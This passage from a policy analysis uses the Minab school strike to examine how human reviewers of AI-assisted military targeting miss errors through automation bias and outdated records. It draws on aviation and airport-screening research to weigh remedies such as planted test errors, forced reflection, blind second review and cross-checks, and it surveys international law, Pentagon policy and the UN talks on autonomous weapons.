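Someone had also already noticed the change. If software had noticed it in 2019 and stored the finding in the same unconnected tool, the target database would still have listed a military site. The finding could have prevented the strike only by changing the record or stopping the target from going forward.

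Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare far more images and public records than people can. That is plausible if someone has told the software to look for such changes, but the software Central Command was using took in the wrong record and recommended the site. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that a similar check might have been possible before the war. Nobody has published how many errors the features miss or how many false alarms they raise, so it is uncertain whether they would have flagged the school.

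### Which failures fit Bainbridge's argument?

Bainbridge's argument explains only some of the reported failures.

| Failure | Could it happen without AI? | Does it fit the irony of automation? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remark did not reach the target database | Yes | No |
| Repeated reviews left the record unchanged | Yes | Only by analogy, if past approvals made reviewers less careful |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Yes | No |
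| Users expected Maven to flag old records | No | Partly |
| Few specialists in civilian harm remained | Yes | Only if leaders cut them because they trusted the software |

The record-keeping failures have a close precedent. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin". People can therefore trust a stored record too much even when no AI is involved.

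The Maven users come closest to Bainbridge's operators. If they took the lack of an alert to mean that a record was sound, they showed automation bias. But Bainbridge argues that people check less because a machine has proved reliable. These users seem to have misunderstood what the machine did, much like the air-defence crews that CSET studied, and no published account shows whether a run of good results had misled them. Investigators also attributed the expectation of an alert only to "some" users, and it is unclear whether any of them handled the Minab site.

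It is also unclear what those users could see. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts about old data were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. An officer who looked only at Maven could have mistaken an unchecked record for a confirmed one if the alerts did not carry over, but would have had less excuse if they did.

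Some evidence suggests that people lost targeting skills, but automation does not seem to have caused the loss. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Bainbridge expected people to lose skills they stopped using, but in this case they stopped using them because the armed forces had changed the work they asked people to do.

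The bypassed warnings fit her argument least. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew the data was old and went ahead anyway, so this was not a lapse of attention. Nor was it automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning from the databases. People on the *Vincennes* also set aside correct information that should have made them hold their fire, though at Minab the reported motive was speed.

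Commanders could reply that a warning attached to many records does not show which ones are wrong. They were also short of time. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Updating the launch sites first made sense, since a missed launcher could kill US troops within hours.

But the remaining checks might not have taken long. Suppose that 500 targets had old records and that an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with a recent image. This would take 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 21 analysts. It would take longer if recent images were missing or hard to interpret. Even then, commanders could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list, because buildings don't move.

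### How much did the human decision matter?

The warnings are the best evidence that people had real control over the strike. According to CNN's sources, people with the authority to delay it knew they were relying on old intelligence. Staff updated the targets that commanders considered urgent, so the military could still check its records when it made checking a priority. Shanahan said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Torpey reports that a UN fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that it had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". On this view, blaming Maven would excuse the people who chose not to recheck the intelligence.

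But the officer who approved the target may have had almost nothing to decide. The file probably described it as a Revolutionary Guard site because the database listed it as one. The software recommended it for the first day, and earlier reviewers had repeatedly accepted it. Any legal opinion or damage estimate in the file probably relied on the same record. A more careful officer with the same file and a few minutes to read it would probably have approved the strike too. Admiral Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions could be true of Minab, but human approval would not have protected the children.

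Both views can be correct because they concern different decisions. Commanders used their judgement when they chose to rely on old records without updating them, and that choice covered many targets at once. After that, approving the school was probably close to a formality. Someone looking only for a human approval of each strike would find one at Minab but would miss the earlier decision, which did most to stop human review from working as a check.

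One disaster cannot show whether the review process was only a nominal check, which exists on paper but rejects few or no wrong nominations. Reviewers may have removed other schools and clinics from the list, and nobody would have reported those removals. To find out, the Pentagon would have to audit the whole target list. The Pentagon's unpublished report might also show whether the officer who approved the strike on the school had seen a warning, or whether someone more senior had already dismissed it.

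## Can the reviewer's task be designed to keep people alert?

A better-designed task can make reviewers examine their evidence more carefully, but in a case like Minab, where the file was wrong, they also need different evidence. There is little tested guidance on designing such tasks or providing such evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that states are still working out which techniques best reduce automation bias, and most of the experiments come from airports, hospitals and laboratories.

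### Bainbridge's own remedies

Some of the remedies in Bainbridge's 1983 paper suit target review better than they suit a power station. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, she recommends shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong. Stopping a power station is expensive, but holding a nomination does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. An armed force could have its software hold any such nomination that lacks a required check, so that nobody has to notice the omission under pressure.

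Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A detector trained on summer images does not fail obviously when it snows, because it keeps drawing yellow boxes that look as trustworthy as before. Software that could recognise unfamiliar conditions might mark the whole batch as unreliable or stop making nominations, although its assessment could also be wrong.

Another of her remedies conflicts with the reasons for buying the software. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a rate they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. A headquarters might have to rank targets by a few simple rules and release each nomination only when a reviewer is free. Commanders who want 1,000 decisions an hour would get far fewer.

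Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events, and even "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people. She rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators watching, because they would stop trusting it. In a study she cites, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work.

### Planting false nominations

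Airports give people more errors to catch without making the machine less reliable. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the fake removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

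*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.2 million of these fakes, which 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9 per cent of the images.

A headquarters could plant wrong nominations in much the same way. At the airport's rate, an analyst who reviews 200 nominations a shift would see about six planted errors every shift, even if real errors turned up only once in five shifts. Reviewing the planted errors would take about 14 minutes at the average pace of 2.4 minutes each.

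Showing screeners fake images should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but Buser and colleagues tested how well the fakes measure screeners' performance, not whether they improve it. The share of fakes that screeners found rose over the four years, but the screeners may have either become more skilled or learned to recognise the same pictures.

Bainbridge's warning about trust applies more to target review than to airport screening. A planted wrong label looks like the targeting software's mistake, whereas a fake gun in an X-ray image seems to belong to a passenger and doesn't make the machine look unreliable. Reviewers would need to find out quickly which errors were planted, or they might start to distrust the software and reject correct nominations.

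### What 48 out of 60 means

An armed force can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, because the testers then know which nominations are wrong. If reviewers catch 48 of 60, the measured catch rate is 80 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in a sample this size, runs from about 68 to 88 per cent, so reviewers might be missing anything from one planted error in eight to one in three. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take roughly 250 planted errors.

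A team can reach that number quickly, since 20 analysts who each see six planted errors in a shift would see 120 in total. Measuring one analyst takes much longer. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 fakes before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Testing guidelines recommend at least 80 per cent, and ideally over 90, if a score can affect someone's job. Reaching 90 per cent took between 357 and 728 fakes per screener in six months, and in the last six-month period no screener saw enough. A headquarters would do better to use the scores to judge its review process than to punish individuals.

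The results can also show when people miss errors. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of airport fakes in which detection declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. A targeting headquarters could compare the first and last hours of a shift, or a quiet week with the opening day of a campaign. If the catch rate fell quickly, the headquarters could move people between tasks more often. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes.

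Testers would also have to plant some correct nominations, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If planted errors do make people more alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the testing continues.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

At the airport, testers also tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In about 1,200 of these tests, screeners found 79 per cent of the items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Screeners who were better at finding fakes were also better at finding real items. Detection rates for fakes were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would catch.

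Fakes may be easier to find partly because some look odd. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images from an airport. In about one fake in six, the item appeared to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an unlikely angle to everything around it. The researchers estimated that removing the odd angles would have raised the share of fakes missed only slightly, from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The flaws appeared in about 45 per cent of fakes among loose items in a tray but only 7 per cent of those in bags, so testers can avoid many of them by choosing better backgrounds.

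Realistic wrong labels may be easier to make for targeting software, since testers can mark a genuine image of a water tanker as a launcher. The software's own past mistakes would be better still, because they show which objects it actually confuses. An outdated record is harder to fake. To test whether reviewers would catch a case like Minab, testers would need a convincing file and evidence against it that a careful reviewer could find.

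An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 45 of the 60 planted errors were wrong labels and 15 were outdated records, and that reviewers caught all the wrong labels but only 3 of the outdated records. Their overall score would be 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent. But if four in five real errors are outdated records, they would catch only about 36 per cent of real errors. The 20 per cent catch rate for outdated records is also very uncertain, with an interval of about 7 to 45 per cent, because it is based on only 15 trials.

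To weight the results properly, the headquarters has to know which errors occur in practice, and it can learn this only by investigating past nominations and strikes. Testers also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge noted that simulators likewise can't reproduce unknown faults, and recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies.

### Keeping a fake target from being struck

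A screener who misses a fake bomb does no harm because the bag contains no bomb, but an analyst who accepts a fake target could set off a real strike. The simplest protection, which airports use, is to remove the fake as soon as the person has decided. The software could also block fire orders for planted nominations, and someone outside the review team could check every strike plan against the list of fakes.

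Even then, an analyst might read the coordinates to a colleague over the phone or copy them into a slide before the software removes the fake. Testers could use coordinates in the open sea, but anyone who looked at a map would spot the fake. They could instead rebuild old cases from places that no available weapon can reach, with the place names hidden. The test would be less realistic because reviewers couldn't use local knowledge, but that is better than risking a strike on a real town.

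If the software removes each fake after the analyst's decision, it never tests the lawyer or the commander, who would need fakes of their own. It would be safer to send one case through the whole chain in an exercise, where nobody has live weapons ready. Buser and colleagues similarly recommend keeping covert tests at airports, because these also cover searches by hand.

They also warn that screeners who learn a suspicious item was not a fake may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An analyst could make the same mistake after flagging a nomination and learning it was not a test. Every real nomination an analyst flags should therefore get a deeper review, much as airport staff inspect a suspicious bag.

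In combat, a fake launcher could take up minutes that reviewers need for a real one, or lead someone to send a drone to look for it. A headquarters could keep fakes out of its most urgent cases and have reviewers work through recordings of similar cases later. This would show whether reviewers could recognise the errors, but probably not how well they had done under the original pressure.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

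If an analyst has to name an object before the software's label appears, the label can't influence that first answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw both.

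| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection recovered almost half of the accuracy that people had lost to the AI's wrong suggestions, but it did not significantly improve their overall results. Judging from the figures, people did slightly worse when the AI was right, getting about 67 per cent correct instead of 72. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more as machines improve. With similar changes, reviewers of 1,000 nominations containing 10 errors would catch about two more errors and reject about 50 more correct nominations. That might be acceptable if a disagreement only led to a second look, but commanders would probably object if it cancelled the strike.

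The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies. In one, people were more likely to agree with an AI's errors if they saw its answer before forming their own. But in another, on medical diagnosis, some people who answered first clung to their answer, while others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

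Forced reflection doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three designs that forced reflection failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. People can see whether a plate holds rice or potatoes, but not whether someone will become violent. Forced reflection may therefore help reviewers more when they check the AI's label for a vehicle than when they check a claim that a man belongs to an armed group.

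The yellow box also shows analysts where to look, so hiding it completely would make them search the image themselves. The software could instead draw a plain outline and have analysts identify the object. Doing this for 200 nominations at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift, though analysts would have spent some of that time looking at the image anyway.

People may resent the extra step. Participants liked an AI system less when it led them to follow fewer of its mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

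Time pressure in combat could undo much of the benefit. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people given less time for their final decision followed the AI more, while those given more time to look beforehand relied more on their own judgement. If nearly all nominations are launchers, a hurried analyst could also type "launcher" every time just to make the label appear, a habit that planted errors would expose.

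### A second reviewer who does not know the first verdict

A second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, since a colleague's approval can influence people just as a machine's label can.

Even then, both reviewers may miss the same errors. If half of the errors are easy and everyone catches them, and each reviewer catches 20 per cent of the hard half, one reviewer catches 60 per cent overall. Two reviewers catch 68 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if their mistakes were independent. To do much better, the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as a newer image or a report that the first didn't read.

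No published study seems to have tested blind second review in targeting. The mammogram study suggests that a fresh reading can catch what an earlier one missed, but those readings took place in a laboratory, on a set of mammograms in which cancers were common. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Two reviewers who see the same yellow box may therefore both follow it.

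Reviewing everything twice would double the work and increase the number of correct nominations that somebody rejects. If each of two reviewers wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct nominations, nearly 10 per cent will be rejected by at least one of them. A headquarters could instead give a second review to one nomination in ten, which would take 48 minutes of an analyst's shift at the usual pace. In a fast campaign, it could reserve second reviews for targets that won't move and treat any disagreement as a reason to wait.

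### Confidence scores, dates and sources

Showing people that the machine is unsure may not help. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the explanation.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI's preferred answer was wrong on 76 of them. When people saw its two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Sending doubtful cases to people is therefore not enough if they also see the AI's answers.

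The age of a record is more useful in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of its own accuracy. A file could show when somebody last confirmed what a building was used for, and keep that date separate from the date of the latest approval. Repeated approvals, like those at Minab, then couldn't make an old record look current. The file could also show whether several reports came from one source, so that reviewers would count three documents copied from the same old map as one piece of evidence.

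A reviewer can read a date in seconds but may need half an hour or more to act on it. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the data was old. Reviewers can also start to disregard a warning when it appears on hundreds of targets. CSET describes how a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots of Air France Flight 447 to recognise what was happening before the plane crashed in 2009. It also reports that drivers could still ignore some of Tesla's safety features after the company changed its driver-assistance software to keep them engaged.

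It might work better to hold a target with an old record until someone has checked its current use. Commanders could still override the hold for an urgent threat, but they would have to override it for a named target instead of dismissing a warning about the whole list.

Summary screens can also discourage checking. Romeo and Conti describe a study of staff selection in which people checked an AI's recommendations less when the display combined the data into broad summaries. But their decisions didn't get worse, so less checking doesn't always mean more errors.

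### When explanations help

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists saw coloured maps of the areas that had influenced an AI's reading of a mammogram. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

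*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, that may explain why results vary. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. An explanation like "This is a launcher because it has four axles and a long tube" can meet that condition, because an analyst can count the axles. "This man is a militant because of patterns in 40,000 phone records" would do so only if the software pointed to a few records that a person could examine.

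Longer explanations don't necessarily help. Romeo and Conti describe one study in which complex explanations increased people's mental load, and another in which very simple ones made people the most vulnerable to wrong advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a large language model to help people predict incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy or overreliance, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time.

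For target review, it might be more useful for the software to show the strongest evidence against a nomination, such as a playground in the latest image. Reviewers would still need time to check that evidence, and a reviewer with only a minute might rely on the software's explanation instead. The software also can't show evidence it hasn't found, so a short list of objections could make a bad nomination look safer than it is.

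### Practice without the machine, and with its failures

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that wasn't practical. Analysts could spend half an hour a shift, about 6 per cent of their working time, searching raw images whose contents the testers already know. The results could show whether the analysts' unaided skill was declining. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

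Reviewers also need to see the machine fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automatic aid that was supposed to raise an alarm when something broke and then diagnose the fault. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail. For about half of the students, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

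In the test that followed, the aid worked nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked the fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well, so the first group seems to have learned the same lesson from a single failure.

The lesson did not carry over to another kind of failure. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information that would have proved it wrong. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them look harder for missed alarms.

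Target reviewers would therefore need to practise with each kind of failure separately. Training on wrong labels may not teach them to question a missing no-strike warning. The experiment also had only 23 students and tested them on the same day, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people used a similar aid before it failed, and found that the failures had stronger effects than the length of use.

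*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This fits the 18 per cent who still missed the alarm, but training that cuts such errors from 80 to 18 per cent is still well worthwhile. Instructions may also help. In the staff selection study, people checked more when they knew the AI could make mistakes, although stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

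Experience helps too, but AI errors can still mislead experienced people. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 27 radiologists in which, when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent in the least experienced group and from 82 to 46 per cent in the most experienced.

CSET recommends setting standards for how well users must understand a system, and possibly retesting them when it changes. Without retesting, reviewers may keep looking for mistakes that the old version made. CSET also cites criticism that Patriot crews practised "rote drills" in training instead of high-level judgement.

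Kahn argues that armed forces could manage these risks better than companies can because they control their users' training and procedures. But a headquarters at war may cancel practice to free people for urgent work, so most of the training would have to happen before the war.

### Where should reviewers spend their time?

Even if each of these measures works, together they could leave too little time for ordinary review. The table applies them to an analyst who has 200 nominations to review in an eight-hour shift.

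| Measure | Minutes per shift |
|---|---|
| Six planted errors | 14 |
| A 30-second first judgement on every nomination | 100 |
| Blind second review of one nomination in ten | 48 |
| Practice without the machine | 30 |
| Total | 192 |

That leaves 288 minutes, or about 86 seconds per nomination on top of the half-minute for the first judgement. Another option is to spend most of the time on the riskiest cases. If the analyst gave ten nominations half an hour each and used no other measures, the other 190 would get 57 seconds each.

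How well this works depends on which ten cases get the thorough review. Suppose four of the 200 nominations are wrong, and an analyst catches 80 per cent of errors in a thorough review, 20 per cent at a glance, and 40 per cent when every case gets the same 2.4 minutes. With equal time, the analyst would catch 1.6 errors on average. If three of the four wrong nominations were among the ten reviewed thoroughly, the analyst would catch an average of 2.6. With ten cases chosen at random, the average would be 0.9.

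Thorough reviews should go to cases where a mistake seems likely or would be especially harmful, such as those with an old record, a single source, or many homes nearby. The machine's confidence is a poor basis for choosing these cases because it can be high even when a record is outdated. A few randomly chosen "safe" cases should also get a thorough review, to test whether the sorting works. Before the Minab strike, analysts updated records in order of threat to US forces. A list ordered by danger to civilians could have put the school much higher.

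In combat, a headquarters could review launchers quickly and spend more time on buildings. It would have to stop commanders from calling every target urgent, because otherwise the quick review meant for a few launchers could become the normal one.

### Automated cross-checks

Software can also compare each nomination with sources that the targeting system didn't use. A search of public maps, for instance, could have produced a warning about the Minab school. A computer can quickly run such a search on thousands of targets, and people then need to examine only the conflicts.

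Suppose 10 of 1,000 nominations have outdated records. A cross-check that flags 7 of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, would produce about 57 warnings. Roughly one in eight would identify a real error. One analyst spending half an hour on each warning would need about 28 hours, less than three 12-hour shifts. This looks like a good use of time, provided reviewers don't start dismissing warnings because most are false.

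Reviewers may also relax when no warning appears. If reviewers alone would catch half of the outdated records and the cross-check independently flags 70 per cent, together they could catch 85 per cent. If reviewers stop looking for anything the software hasn't flagged, they will catch at most 70 per cent. That is still better than half, but reviewers who used to catch 80 per cent would do worse with the cross-check than without it.

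Gaps in public maps increase this danger. A map may not show a school that opened last month, a clinic in a private house or families sheltering in an empty office. An enemy could also add false schools to protect military sites. The search could fail because a town has no map data or the connection is down. Bainbridge raised this kind of problem when she asked who notices that an alarm has stopped working.

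A green tick would be a bad way to report that the search found nothing. The screen could show "no school found on a map last updated in 2021" or "no map data for this area", and the software could hold the nomination if the search had not run. Testers should also plant some outdated records that the cross-check is known to miss. The students who had seen their aid miss an alarm were much less likely to rely on it when it gave no alert, and reviewers may need to see a map miss something too.

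## What do law and military rules require of the human check?

The law of war requires armed forces to verify their targets, but they can choose whether to plant false nominations or hide the machine's label. The law sets no minimum time for the check, and neither do most military rules on AI.

### Verification and doubt

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection, such as that given to hospitals. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These duties apply to every attack, whether the target came from an informant or from software.

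Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, attackers who are in doubt about a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, must presume that it is not in military use.

Neither article gives a percentage. If one listing in ten is wrong, as Israeli officers believed of Lavender, a commander might argue that the remaining doubt is too small to matter. Britain declared when it ratified the treaty that the presumption of civilian status applies only where substantial doubt remains. But Article 57 first required reviewers to consult a second source if they had time and it could show which listings were wrong, however accurate the listings were on average. The commander's argument applies only to doubt that no feasible check could remove.

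The presumption also depends on someone having doubts. In the experiment with eye cases, clinicians grew more confident even when the AI had led them to a wrong answer. A reviewer with the same misplaced confidence would have no doubt to resolve in a civilian's favour.

Blanchard and Bruun ask how far people may rely on decision-support systems to meet these duties, and warn that a reviewer may become a passive approver. The law doesn't expect a commander to examine every photograph personally, since commanders have always relied on their staff. But relying on software is hard to call reasonable if nobody knows how often it is wrong about this kind of target.

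### Which states must comply?

More than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine, are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The International Committee of the Red Cross also lists the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the protocol.

The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. It used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under this wording, the presumption applies even before anyone doubts that a target is military. But an outdated database entry also counts as available information, so the presumption alone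 might not have protected the school in Minab.

CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no other explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI between detection and strike. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Even if that is true of every strike, it doesn't show that anyone verified the targets properly.

### Does "feasible" shrink when the pace rises?

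Britain and several other states interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has accepted the same definition in a landmine treaty. A reviewer with three minutes can't do an hour of checking, so on a narrow reading, a faster pace reduces how much checking the law requires.

This reading is weak because the commander often sets the pace. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, and planners can add reviewers or postpone targets. The 20 reviewers in the hypothetical headquarters had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day, but would have had 72 minutes for each if the same targets had been spread over five days. Whether that was feasible depends on the target. A commander may have a strong reason to destroy every air-defence radar on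 the first day, before the enemy can shoot down aircraft, but a much weaker one to hit a naval storehouse that morning.

Commanders can reply that speed is a military consideration, because a slower campaign may give the enemy time to fire more missiles, some of which will hit civilians. The law allows for this argument, but it would be hard to make for 1,000 targets at once. No international court seems to have ruled on a case in which a commander created the shortage of review time.

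The closest guidance comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal. In 2000 the committee wrote that the duty to do everything feasible is high but not absolute, and that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. It also thought that a few mistakes do not necessarily mean the precautions were inadequate if those precautions had worked in a very high percentage of cases. This was legal advice and not a judgment, but it matters for AI-assisted targeting because an armed force that never measures its catch rate would struggle to show that its precautions usually work.

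Better technology can also expand what is feasible. Twenty years ago, no staff could have compared thousands of buildings with recent images and public maps in an afternoon. If software can do that now, a commander who has it and doesn't use it will find it harder to claim to have done everything feasible.

### What do military policies say about the quality of review?

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to a congressional researcher cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), it doesn't require manual control. A person could assess the area and release a weapon that then operates by itself.

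The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is more specific about equipment. It calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements are useful for target review, but they apply to weapon systems. The directive covers a weapon that points out targets to its own operator, but it appears not to cover staff software such as Maven, which recommends targets to a headquarters.

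In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) describes a regulatory gap in the use of AI to develop targets. DiNapoli objects to the phrase "human in the loop" partly because it sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. The paper proposes meaningful human control as the standard, and DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies something like it in a disjointed way.

Policy in 2026 has mostly moved towards speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote the line "speed wins" from a January memo on AI by Hegseth. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that the memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon directive containing that requirement seems to remain in force, since in July the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established. Tan's *The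 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published the same month, argued for updating the directive's definitions. No revised directive seems to have appeared since. An earlier law requires officials to brief Congress within 30 days if the Pentagon changes the directive.

The Pentagon also approved changes to its joint targeting doctrine in April, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026). The changes reportedly cover "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. The source is a software company's blog, so it is weaker evidence than the doctrine itself.

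According to a Pentagon memo of 9 March, reported by Bloomberg (2026), making Maven a formal programme would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for its performance. Such tests could measure how often the software is wrong, but they would have to include human reviewers to measure how many of its errors reviewers catch.

More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a US initiative. They agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, in order to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it isn't legally binding and sets no test of whether the training works, so a state could comply with an hour-long slide presentation. The nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people defer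 to it more, and the spacecraft experiment suggests that trainees need to see each kind of failure.

Allied wording is similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An inspector couldn't use either phrase to decide whether a 20-second review was too short.

| Text | Does it cover decision-support systems? | What it asks of the person | Status |
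|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, because it covers every attack | Everything feasible to verify the target | Binding on its parties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Apparently only within a weapon system | Appropriate human judgment | Pentagon policy, with waivers |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Training against automation bias | Voluntary |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | No | Human judgement and control | Still in negotiation |
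| House defence bill | Yes | Left to Pentagon guidelines | Not yet law |

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In early 2026, some participants complained that the draft under discussion had lost language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Traceability matters for human review because investigators need to reconstruct what the machine recommended and what the person did in response.

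The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states backed a legally binding agreement at the review conference in Geneva in November, but all 128 parties to the convention had to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States among the opponents.

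The conference settled for continuing to draft the text until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether it should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Even a binding treaty would probably not have covered Gospel, Lavender and Maven, because a person approves each strike. Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision-support systems like these to the existing talks, start a separate process, or take no special approach. They think any of these options is defensible, but urge states to consider a separate process. Adding decision support to talks that have just failed to agree on weapons could slow them further. But leaving it out would let armed forces avoid any future ban by adding an approval button to an autonomous system and calling it decision support. To prevent this, a treaty would need some standard for the quality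 of the approval.

### The bills in Congress

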